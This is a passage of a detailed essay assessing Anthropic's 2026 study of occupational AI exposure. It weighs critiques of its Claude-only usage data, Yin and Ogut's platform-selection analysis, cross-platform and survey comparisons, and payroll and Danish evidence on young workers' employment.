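A defense based on rankings doesn't work for the study's most widely shared chart, which shows levels. For each broad category of work, a blue area shows what language models could do and a much smaller red area shows observed exposure. Anthropic explains that the red area shows how people use Claude in professional settings, then says that "AI is far from reaching its theoretical capabilities". The Forbes objection applies fully to this step from Claude to AI in general.

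Many readers also took the red area of the chart to represent AI use in general. The caption in Angelo's report described it as actual AI adoption. SmarterX summarized the study as finding 94% potential use and 33% actual use, although both figures cover only computer and mathematical occupations and the second comes from Claude's records. The day after the study's release, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge praised it as careful and honest about its limits, but read the chart as evidence that the AI industry was wrong again, which assumes that the red area represents every company's products.

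The size of the error probably varies by field. Claude is popular in computer work, so its records likely include most of the tasks that people in that field bring to any AI, and missing data probably explains little of the gap between 94% and 33%. More AI use could be missing from the records in office and administrative work, where a secretary whose employer pays for Microsoft's assistant has little reason to open Claude.

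Other critics objected to the blue area. 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet*, published the same month, reports that the technology journalist Christopher Mims called the theoretical capability figures made up and the chart close to meaningless. "Made up" is too strong, because Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 apply a written rule to each task, and they published the rule. But the ratings are still judgments about what software might achieve, and Mims is right that the blue area is a very different kind of evidence from a count of conversations.

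The chart's label compounds the problem by describing the blue area as the share of tasks that language models "could theoretically perform", when the 2023 rule was only about saving time. A lawyer who drafts a contract in two hours instead of four still performs the task, but the task gets a full score under the rule. Readers who took 94% to mean that AI could do nearly all of a programmer's work by itself were relying on the label, which the ratings don't support.

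The ratings were also nearly three years old by March 2026. Models had improved since 2023, so the blue area is probably too small for 2026 and the true gap wider than the chart shows. Including AI use outside Claude would have the opposite effect, making the red area larger in many fields and the gap narrower. Readers can't tell from the chart which error is bigger.

The doubts about β matter much less for the ranking of jobs, because the ratings exclude so little of Claude's actual use. Someone who agrees entirely with Mims can reject the blue area and still keep most of the red one, whereas the Forbes objection casts doubt on the red area itself.

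### Hiring and pay

The last step of the objection conflates two problems with different remedies. If every AI company pooled its records, researchers could see every task that anyone in the country gave to an AI. That would eliminate platform selection, but the records would still not include hiring decisions or pay.

The records could show, for instance, that an advertising agency now drafts most of its copy with AI, but not whether the agency passed the savings on to clients and won more business, let two copywriters go, or kept everyone and stopped giving raises. A client might also stop paying the agency and write his own advertisements with a chatbot. His conversations would reasonably count toward the copywriters' exposure, but the records would not show that he had canceled a contract.

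Usage logs contain no payroll data, which is a reason not to read the exposure scores as job losses. But a study can still use the scores to examine employment by joining them to payroll data or, as Massenkoff and McCrory did, to a national survey.

The objection is right that the March study cannot show how AI affected wages, but wrong about why. The only reason is that Massenkoff and McCrory did not test for it. They could have tried, using the scores they already had and the earnings data from the survey they used.

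### Critics who wanted something else counted

404 Media came closest to the objection in Forbes, arguing that no study of AI's effect on the labor market should extrapolate from one tool to all the others. 404 Media conceded that people may use Claude for ordinary work more than they use other products. This helps Anthropic slightly, because a product that people mainly use at work is a better source for a study of workplace tasks than one they mainly use for entertainment.

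The article's main complaint was that the research leaves out two very popular uses of AI: making pornography and mass-producing low-quality content and spam. According to the article, these uses harm the livelihoods of artists, journalists, musicians, adult performers and small website owners.

Observed exposure can't detect this way of losing work. The score rises when people give an AI the tasks that make up an occupation, and it counts only work-related use. An illustrator can lose sales because strangers have filled an online marketplace with generated pictures, even if no employer ever gave her tasks to a machine. Much of that material comes from image and video generators made by companies other than Anthropic, so the example fits both criticisms, that the study relies on a single tool and that it misses some harms. The unemployment survey might not register her loss either, because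 if she still sells a few pictures a month, she has work even though her income has fallen.

Josh Bersin, an analyst who writes about human resources, had a more basic objection to breaking jobs down into tasks. His March 7 article, *Why Anthropic's Economic and Jobs Research on AI Exposure Is Misleading* (Bersin, 2026), praised the company's research and observed that almost none of the studies clearly showed the expected job destruction. In a podcast episode, *Understanding The US Job Numbers And Why Anthropic's Economic Report Is Misleading*, he argued that exposure does not reflect how AI changes jobs, companies and the economy.

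Adding data from every other chatbot would not answer Bersin's objection, because it would only make the count of tasks more accurate. Lightcast's *The AI Displacement Delusion* makes a similar argument. Lightcast, which sells labor market data, welcomes the use of real usage records but argues that organizations, not AI, decide what happens to jobs. It draws on the analyst Cole Napper's description of a job as a bundle of tasks, skills and organizational choices. For example, two banks that automated the same share of a loan officer's tasks would have identical scores, even if one cut the job and the other sent its loan officers out to find new customers.

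Bersin's main evidence, from Lightcast's own data, was that demand for software engineers remained strong although their work is among the most exposed. This is a fair challenge to the study's wording. Massenkoff and McCrory introduce observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk", and if programmers rank highest on such a measure, their job prospects should eventually worsen. The challenge to the study's results is weaker, because the flat unemployment figures fit Bersin's observation well. Strong total demand can also coexist with fewer openings for beginners, the only area where the study found signs of a decline.

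Bersin thought exposure scores lead people to expect job losses that may never come, while 404 Media thought the scores leave out losses already under way. The Forbes objection doesn't favor either view, since a ranking based on one product's users could err in either direction.

### Anthropic's stake in the results

Anthropic sells the product it was studying, and its interests are mixed. The March study reported high exposure scores, which advertise Claude's abilities to customers and investors, and reassuring unemployment figures, which are useful to a company facing public anger and possible regulation over lost jobs.

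Built In, a site for technology workers, asked in April why Anthropic had run the study when it did, and noted that its coding tool, Claude Code, had fed fears of a collapse among traditional software companies. Bohnsack, in *The Quiet Displacement*, found the result on unemployment useful but thought the report begins with the question of displacement and gradually steers readers away from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), the Guardian quoted researchers in October 2026 who doubted the motives behind a later Anthropic report, on AI in its own workplace, as the company approached an expected stock market listing.

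None of this shows that anyone distorted the March results. Massenkoff and McCrory thank four people listed separately from their company colleagues for comments on earlier versions: Martha Gimbel, Anders Humlum, Evan Rose and Nathan Wilmers. Humlum is an economist known for his research on AI and employment. Such comments make an elementary error or a crude bias less likely, though they are not an independent audit. Anthropic's economists also did not simply repeat their employer's message. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) contrasted McCrory's view that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

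Outsiders can check much of the work. The unemployment data and the 2023 ratings are public, and other researchers have already rebuilt versions of the score from Anthropic's published usage totals. But outsiders cannot reread the conversations behind those totals to see whether Claude assigned them to the right tasks or correctly judged which were for work.

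## A May 2026 test of how Claude's user base shapes the results

The Forbes objection assumes that another company's data would have led to different results. In May 2026, Yin and Ogut, both at Northwestern University, examined that assumption. They repeatedly estimated the relationship between AI exposure and employment, using a different exposure score each time, and measured how much the estimate changed.

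### Claude's conversations and the workforce

Yin and Ogut describe the mismatch between a product's users and the workforce with a representation ratio, written ψ (the Greek letter psi):

ψ = an occupation's share of the platform's conversations ÷ its share of US employment

ψ is 1 when an occupation's share of the conversation data equals its share of the workforce. In February 2026, computer and mathematical work made up 32.3% of Claude.ai conversations but 3.4% of jobs, so its ψ was 32.3 ÷ 3.4, or 9.5. For food preparation, ψ was 0.7 ÷ 8.8, or 0.08.

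| Occupational group | Share of jobs | Share of Claude.ai | Share of API | ψ, Claude.ai | ψ, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Teaching and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

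Teaching is overrepresented on Claude.ai and underrepresented in the API, while office work is the other way around. The occupations that Claude.ai overrepresents also tend to pay more and employ more graduates. Appel and colleagues had already reported that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to require more education than tasks in the economy as a whole.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

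Let E be an occupation's true exposure, the share of its tasks that AI can take over or assist with at comparable quality. Yin and Ogut write the score that researchers get from a platform's records as

platform score = ψ × E + η + u

The term η (eta) is the error that arises if people in an occupation use the platform for an unrepresentative selection of their tasks. For instance, accountants might ask Claude about spreadsheets but prepare tax returns with another program. The term u is random noise.

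If two occupations both have a true exposure of 0.4, but ψ is 5 for one and 0.5 for the other, their platform scores are 2.0 and 0.2, ignoring the errors. This tenfold gap doesn't reflect any difference in what AI can do in the two jobs.

Collecting more conversations reduces u, because random errors average out, but it doesn't change ψ. If Anthropic doubled its sample by drawing on the same kinds of users, computer work would still make up about 32% of it, and the larger sample would only describe those users more precisely.

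The error then carries over into any study that relates the score to employment. If b is the true effect of exposure, the estimate tends toward

b × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

where λ is the average rise in the platform score for each unit of true exposure, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of whatever else is in the score. With κ at 4, a platform whose λ is 1 would give an estimate of 0.8b, and one whose λ is 2 would give 0.47b. The labor market is the same in both cases.

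### What happened when the data changed

Yin and Ogut tested this with ten scores. Five are simply shares of Claude conversations, from Claude.ai or the API at different dates. Two come from Microsoft's Copilot, and three combine β with Claude usage to approximate observed exposure. The researchers reweighted some of the ten to match the workforce.

The employment data come from the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey. They cover wage and salary workers aged 16 to 64 from 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million person-year observations (one person in one year) across 553 occupations. A difference-in-differences comparison shows whether employment after 2022 changed more in occupations with higher scores, after allowing for occupation, state, year and personal characteristics such as age and education. The method is the same for every score, but the samples differ somewhat because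 some scores lack certain occupations. In the main comparison, they range from 8.6 million to 12.3 million observations.

The table gives the change in the employment rate, in percentage points, that goes with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Exposure score | 2015–2024 | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic score | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Anthropic score, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
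| Anthropic score with February 2026 usage | −0.155 | −0.001 |
| Claude.ai share, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai share, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Claude.ai share, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| API share, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| API share, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

An estimate of −0.139 means about 14 fewer people in work out of every 10,000. The paper's best-known result is that the estimates differ by a factor of 1.9 (−0.222 divided by −0.116). Both figures come from Claude.ai data collected fourteen months apart, and the Copilot estimate lies between them. In this test, when Anthropic collected its data mattered at least as much as which company's data the researchers used.

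The factor of 1.9 excludes the reweighted scores. The appendix reports a spread of 22.4 when they are included. Some of the variation may also be due to chance, because a formal test did not quite rule out that all ten employment estimates share one true value. The same test did rule this out for wages and labor-force participation.

Yin and Ogut also rebuilt the Anthropic score separately for Claude.ai and the API at three dates. The Claude.ai versions gave −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076, and the API versions gave +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055. They argue that the two channels share a model and a classification method, so the opposite signs must come from differences between their users.

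The disagreement between the Claude.ai and API estimates is weak, since none of the three API estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero and both channels give negative estimates with plain conversation shares. Without the pandemic years, all three Claude.ai estimates turn positive and two of the API estimates turn negative.

The main result also depends on 2020 and 2021. When Yin and Ogut drop those years, the estimate for the Anthropic score goes from −0.139 to −0.003. This is probably because the pandemic put many people in low-exposure, in-person jobs out of work, and their later recovery made the exposed occupations look worse by comparison. The estimates for Copilot and for the latest Claude.ai data hardly shrink, so the choice of data matters even more without those years. But the main text gives the spread without 2020 and 2021 as 1.8, while the appendix puts it above 100.

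The paper also contradicts itself on whether exposed and unexposed occupations were moving in parallel before ChatGPT. One passage reports that all seven scores tested passed a check for this, another reports that six of ten failed, and the appendix shows six of seven failing. If most of the scores did fail, the figures in the table are not effects of AI. They would still show that the estimate changes with the score, which is what Yin and Ogut set out to demonstrate.

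### How close the rebuilt score is to Anthropic's

Yin and Ogut describe observed exposure as β weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, but Anthropic's measure uses a threshold. They may therefore have tested a measure of their own rather than Anthropic's.

Yin and Ogut's baseline scores appear to be very close to the ones Anthropic published. The highest is 0.745, which matches the 75% Anthropic reported for computer programmers. The relationship with official job projections is also similar. Anthropic reported 0.6 points less projected growth per 10 points of exposure. The baseline score has a standard deviation of 13.3 points, so this implies about 0.8 points less growth per standard deviation, and Yin and Ogut get 0.70. Rounding and different weights could explain the difference.

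The versions for other dates depart further from the original. For one set, Yin and Ogut multiply β by the time a task takes and by its share of the occupation's conversations, with no threshold and no extra weight for automated use. Observed exposure can't exceed 1, yet one of the rebuilt scores reaches 1.07. Two versions that both use February 2026 data give employment estimates of −0.155 and −0.083, which differ by nearly the headline factor of 1.9. How researchers combine the inputs can therefore matter as much as whose conversations they use.

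An appendix table shows how much plain conversation counts differ from Anthropic's measure. It compares the most exposed quarter of occupations in the March study with the top quarter under other scores, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of occupations in both groups by the number in either. The index is 0.19 for Claude.ai's February 2026 conversation shares and 0.28 for Copilot. If the groups are equal in size, about 32% of the occupations match for Claude.ai and 44% for Copilot, compared with 25% expected from random selection.

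Microsoft's Copilot score thus agrees with Anthropic's list better than Claude's raw conversation counts do. The score rates how applicable AI is to each occupation, so it resembles observed exposure more than a conversation count does. Estimates based only on conversation shares, including the two behind the factor of 1.9, are therefore weak evidence of how observed exposure would change if it were calculated from another company's data.

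Yin and Ogut compared the lists but did not repeat the March study's unemployment test with another company's scores. Their paper therefore doesn't show whether the study's main result, flat unemployment, would hold with those scores. The low overlap between the lists is a reason to run that test.

### What reweighting removes

Yin and Ogut correct for platform selection with workforce reweighting, which divides each occupation's score by its ψ. This lowers the scores of overrepresented occupations and raises those of underrepresented ones. In the earlier example, 2.0 ÷ 5 and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 both give 0.4, the true exposure.

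After this adjustment, the employment estimate for the Anthropic score falls from −0.139 to −0.010, a drop of 93%. For Copilot it falls by 42%. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller drop for Copilot because its mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's, which leaves less to correct. However, the 95% confidence interval around the reweighted Anthropic estimate runs from about −0.10 to +0.08, so the true reduction could be much smaller than 93%. And when the researchers leave out the pandemic years, they find no effect even before the adjustment.

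Dividing by ψ also assumes that the score was proportional to ψ. That is true of a plain conversation share, but observed exposure depends on volume only through the threshold. If two occupations both score 0.60, but one has a ψ of 10 and the other a ψ of 0.5, reweighting changes their scores to 0.06 and 1.2, even though the first occupation's many conversations had barely raised its score. As a result, large occupations with few conversations move to the top of the ranking, led by customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The highest reweighted score is about 14 standard deviations above the average, compared with five before, so a few occupations can dominate the estimate.

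A high ψ doesn't necessarily mean bias, either. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* calculates the same ratio from US Claude.ai data for August 2025, with 12 for writers and 0.7 for lawyers, and interprets it as a measure of how intensively each occupation uses AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, show why both interpretations are partly right. They write the number of chats about a task as

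chats = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time

Dividing by employment roughly removes the first factor. The other two would remain even in a complete record of all AI use in the country. Using one company's records adds a fourth factor, the share of those chats that go to that company, and only this factor is platform selection.

In a survey from late 2024, 54.7% of computer and mathematical workers had used AI at work, compared with 9.6% of food preparation workers, a ratio of nearly 6. On Claude.ai, ψ is about 120 times as large for the first group as for the second. Differences in adoption explain some of that gap, and the rest could come from how often people use AI, how Claude sorts the conversations, or who chooses Claude. Reweighting removes all of these effects together. Yin and Ogut found that occupations with a higher ψ tend to report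 more AI use, with a correlation of 0.39 for Claude.ai.

They treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true effect. This requires an "ordering condition", meaning that the unusual selection of tasks within occupations must distort the result in the same direction as the unusual mix of occupations. They consider this plausible because early users may pick the most rewarding tasks as well as work in the most suitable jobs, but they acknowledge that current data can't confirm it.

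Their algebra raises a further difficulty. Before estimating anything, Yin and Ogut rescale each score so that one unit equals one standard deviation. This cancels the stretching that λ describes and leaves, approximately,

estimate = true effect per standard deviation × correlation between the score and true exposure

A correlation can't exceed 1, so an imperfect score can weaken or reverse an estimate but never inflate it. By that logic, the fall from −0.139 to −0.010 means the reweighted score tracks true exposure much less closely than the original. The original estimate could be too large only if something other than AI, such as layoffs at technology firms, reduced employment in the occupations that Claude overrepresents, but the derivation assumes that no such factor exists.

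Reweighting also weakens the link between observed exposure and projected job growth. A one-standard-deviation increase in the original exposure score is associated with 0.70 points less projected growth from 2024 to 2034, compared with 0.38 points for the reweighted score. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference, 45% of the original figure, to Claude's mix of occupations. The interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.72, so this reduction is uncertain too.

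Replacing the score altogether has a larger effect. Copilot's score is associated with 1.50 points less projected growth, and the ChatGPT data with 1.74 points more. The ChatGPT figure deserves little weight, because the public data sort all work into five broad groups and give every occupation in a group the same value. But a survey of workers' own AI use, covering 270 occupations, also gives a positive figure, 1.67. Occupations where more people report using AI are generally ones the government expects to grow. The March study cited the projections as some validation of its measure, but that support now seems to depend on which data are used.

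Yin and Ogut imagine a $10 billion retraining fund. If it were divided among occupations by their share of Claude conversations instead of their share of employment, $3.87 billion would shift to well-paid occupations with many graduates. The example is a reason not to set budgets by raw conversation counts. It doesn't show where AI puts workers at risk, because the employment-based rule only reflects the size of each occupation.

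Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the paper publicly. Bick and colleagues cite it when discussing unrepresentative users and note that the early Claude and ChatGPT studies both left out employer accounts.

### Claude compared with ChatGPT and Copilot

Bick and colleagues compared AI use across published data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and their own national survey of workers. They divided AI use among 332 work activities and calculated how closely the sources agree on each activity's share and on how the activities rank.

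| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude and the survey | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT and the survey | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Copilot and the survey | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The products' usage shares match poorly because each product has a few very large categories. Designing computer systems or applications accounts for 16.7% of Claude use, and editing written material accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use. Copilot's largest category accounts for 23.2% of its use, and its leading activities include looking up information and responding to customers' problems. The rankings of categories match much better, which helps a measure like observed exposure that largely disregards volume.

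Claude's data also match the survey better than ChatGPT's or Copilot's do, even though so much of Claude's use is programming. On this evidence, switching to either competitor would not have brought Anthropic closer to what workers report, though Forbes' objection to relying on one product is sound in principle.

The datasets are not fully comparable. The Claude data come from a March 2025 release and the ChatGPT data from a February 2026 release. OpenAI counts single messages, Anthropic counts whole conversations, and Microsoft can divide one conversation among several activities.

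Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from the way software sorts chats. An economics professor who asks an AI to analyze data is, in O\*NET's terms, researching a topic in her field. A classifier given only the chat may label it as analyzing data to identify trends, which isn't on O\*NET's list for economics professors. This inflates the counts for general activities. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as editing, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity.

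This problem would persist even if every AI company pooled its records. It can also affect observed exposure, since a conversation filed under a general task doesn't count toward the specific task's threshold. Bick and colleagues conclude that exposure measures built on sorted chats, including the March study's, are probably inaccurate. However, their comparison tests shares of use, which matter less in Anthropic's formula than in the other measures.

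How much AI use Claude's records miss depends on how popular each product is. In the late 2024 survey, which let respondents name several products, 12.3% of the people who used AI at work used Claude, 73.1% used ChatGPT, and 46.0% used Google's Gemini. The survey predates the launch of Claude Code, so Claude's share has probably risen since.

### Asking workers directly

A survey can include users of any AI product, as well as people who use none. Bick and colleagues run the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

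Nobody could answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the survey asks respondents for their occupation and shows them its ten most important activities according to O\*NET. They mark the ones they do, then the ones for which they regularly use AI. This gives an adoption rate, the share of people doing a particular kind of work who use AI for it. Usage logs can't provide this rate because they don't record who did the same work without AI.

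Across four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, 81.2% of computer programmers used AI at work, which fits their first place in the March study. The study also ranked customer service representatives and data entry keyers near the top, but only 30.1% and 26.7% of them used AI at work. Bick and colleagues would have expected 61% and 56%, based on how suitable those workers' tasks are for AI.

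The low survey figures don't prove that Anthropic ranked these jobs too high. Customer service representatives rank high largely because of API use, and a representative whose company now sends easier calls to an AI system could truthfully say she doesn't use AI. AI use that replaces workers rather than assisting them may appear in usage logs but not in a survey of workers. The figures do cast doubt on the idea that most people in these occupations were already working with AI.

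In the survey, occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI, and no detailed activity has an adoption rate above 70%. Observed exposure gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so any comparison based on it groups heavy users with people who have never tried AI. If AI affects the two groups differently, an average for the whole occupation could hide the difference, whichever company supplied the data.

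Surveys also have weaknesses. Respondents may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound. Their respondents come from a commercial online panel, not a random sample of Americans, although the weighted results closely match official statistics on earnings and industry. The ten-activity limit leaves out part of every job, and the task questions don't measure how much working time AI takes over. The four waves included about 13,900 employed respondents, too few for reliable rates in many occupations.

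The Census Bureau asks about AI use in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, which also covers nonusers. Yin and Ogut observe that a single round of such a survey is often too small to give rates for detailed occupations, and that these surveys contain less information about tasks than usage logs do. A national survey can show whether office workers as a group use AI more than they did a year ago, but it will seldom include enough bookkeepers or paralegals to measure the change in either occupation.

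## What payroll, register and wage data show

Payroll records and government registers show who has a job and what it pays, and they cover workers regardless of which AI tools they use, if any. They seldom record AI use, so researchers usually rank occupations by an exposure score from another source. If that score is based on Claude usage data, the Forbes objection still applies, however complete the employment data are.

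### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted the occupations in a sample of ADP's records into five groups by β and tracked employment in each group by age. In the November 2025 version of their paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

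The 16% comes from a regression that compares workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts all its hiring by a tenth because few people want loans, hiring falls equally for young analysts and young security guards, so the cut doesn't affect the estimate.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the records to June 2026 and adopted a simpler headline figure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were now 89, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall is

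1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 0.19, or 19%

The gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025, so it has widened. But the 19% isn't comparable with the earlier 16%, because it comes from a simpler measure that doesn't remove the ups and downs of individual firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the simpler figure because it requires no modeling choices. They acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that their estimates with firm controls became more sensitive to how they set up the regression after they improved the way they match job titles to occupations, although the estimates still pointed the same way. This weakens the November result, since the firm controls were its main protection against the possibility that exposed workers happened to work at struggling firms.

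Across all ages, employment in the sample rose about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed group. This is compatible with the finding for 22- to 25-year-olds because few workers are that young. They made up only 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks a similar ADP sample every month.

The decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the call center that replaces only half the people who leave. Dismissals and resignations contributed less.

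The ADP sample includes only full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data throughout the period, so it leaves out new businesses and failed ones. It also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in the occupation from the same worker's other records where they could. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and it shrinks when the researchers control for education. That shrinkage could mean that something else hurt occupations that require degrees, or that AI mainly affects those occupations, in which case the control removes part of its effect.

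Government records support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared combinations of industry and state. In the most AI-exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The data are grouped by industry, so they can't separate a bank's programmers from its tellers, but they aren't limited to ADP's payroll clients.

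### Whether AI caused the decline

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured an effect of AI. Their critics mostly accept that young people in exposed occupations have done badly but dispute the cause.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, which has its own interest in reassuring news about AI and jobs. In 238 million US job advertisements, they found that openings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. By June 2023, almost half of the fall in young workers' employment in software engineering and customer service had already happened. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT with the data protection large companies required until August 2023. For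 AI to have caused the earlier fall, firms would have had to rebuild their work around an unreliable chatbot within months.

They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

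The later finding that reduced hiring explains most of the decline fits this argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, but a lasting cut in hiring that began in 2022 could still have been widening the gap in 2025. Such a cut would shrink the youngest group for up to four years, until everyone hired at the old rate had turned 26.

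Iscenko and Curto Millet's preferred explanation is the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, industries they regard as especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on rates and has little exposure to AI. But they concede that, with firm controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall.

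Tucker's estimates lie between these positions. Surprise changes in monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025, but they don't explain the rapid drop in hiring. Tucker also found some signs that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

The most extensive rebuttal, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), uses unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in exposed groups normally have a much lower risk than others, but the gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022. The risk in exposed groups then leveled off after ChatGPT's release, when AI should have begun to push it up. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently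 to interest rates, exposure after the release explained almost nothing more. However, interest rates and AI use both rose in 2022 and 2023, so their effects are hard to separate in national data.

Benefit claims also miss many of the people whose job prospects are in dispute, because new graduates often can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, and this gap appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But AI could still explain why unemployment risk for computer and mathematical workers rose after the release in a few states, including California and Washington.

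Other researchers propose different causes. Lambert and Schindler, whose work the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes, found that exposure to remote work can explain the falling share of junior hires, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, a post on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's blog, suggests that companies have turned young employees into freelancers, who don't appear in payroll records. The ADP sample would lose anyone who made that switch. But the post gives no figures, and the switch would have to be much more common among the young and in exposed occupations to produce the observed gap.

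The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has published analyses on both sides. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) blames a labor market with little hiring or firing, which hurts people looking for a first job. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes 45% of the fall in young workers' employment rate to what it calls AI job demand.

There is strong evidence that hiring of young people in exposed occupations fell, and that some of the decline had causes unrelated to chatbots. Most of the argument that AI contributed now concerns 2024 and later, when more firms used AI and the models were better.

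### Danish workers and workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers directly whether they used chatbots instead of relying on exposure scores. In late 2024 they surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Of the 115,000 people invited, 25,000 responded, from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark then linked each person's answers to their official record of earnings and hours.

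Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar nonusers, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect on earnings, hours or hourly pay two years after the release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result held for daily users and in each of the 11 occupations studied.

The 2% limit excludes a dramatic change but is less informative about a modest one. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3%. If employers had passed half of that on as higher pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, which the newer estimates can't exclude.

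About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved to a different occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. The faster growth may be due as much to the kind of people who change occupations as to the chatbots.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting chatbots weren't driving the decline. Those firms hired and lost young workers at much the same rates as others. This is some of the best evidence against AI as the cause, though comparing firms can miss effects that reach adopters and nonadopters alike. For example, if small businesses start drafting their own contracts with a chatbot, a law firm that has banned AI could need fewer junior lawyers,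 and so could a rival that encourages it.

By contrast, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. They used résumés and job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements show which firms use general-purpose chatbots. The Danish records end in December 2024, before the newer AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

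The Danish results come from a survey that covered every chatbot and from tax data on outcomes. They don't use Claude's usage records. Claude appears only in the acknowledgments, where the two economists thank a research assistant and Claude Code.

### Tracking unemployment with another exposure score

A study that doesn't use Claude data has now produced a result close to the March 2026 study's main finding, flat unemployment. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), also uses the Current Population Survey, but it ranks occupations with a score that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT or Claude existed. They based the score on the human abilities each job requires.

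From 2022 to 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore

0.77 − 0.85 = −0.08 percentage points

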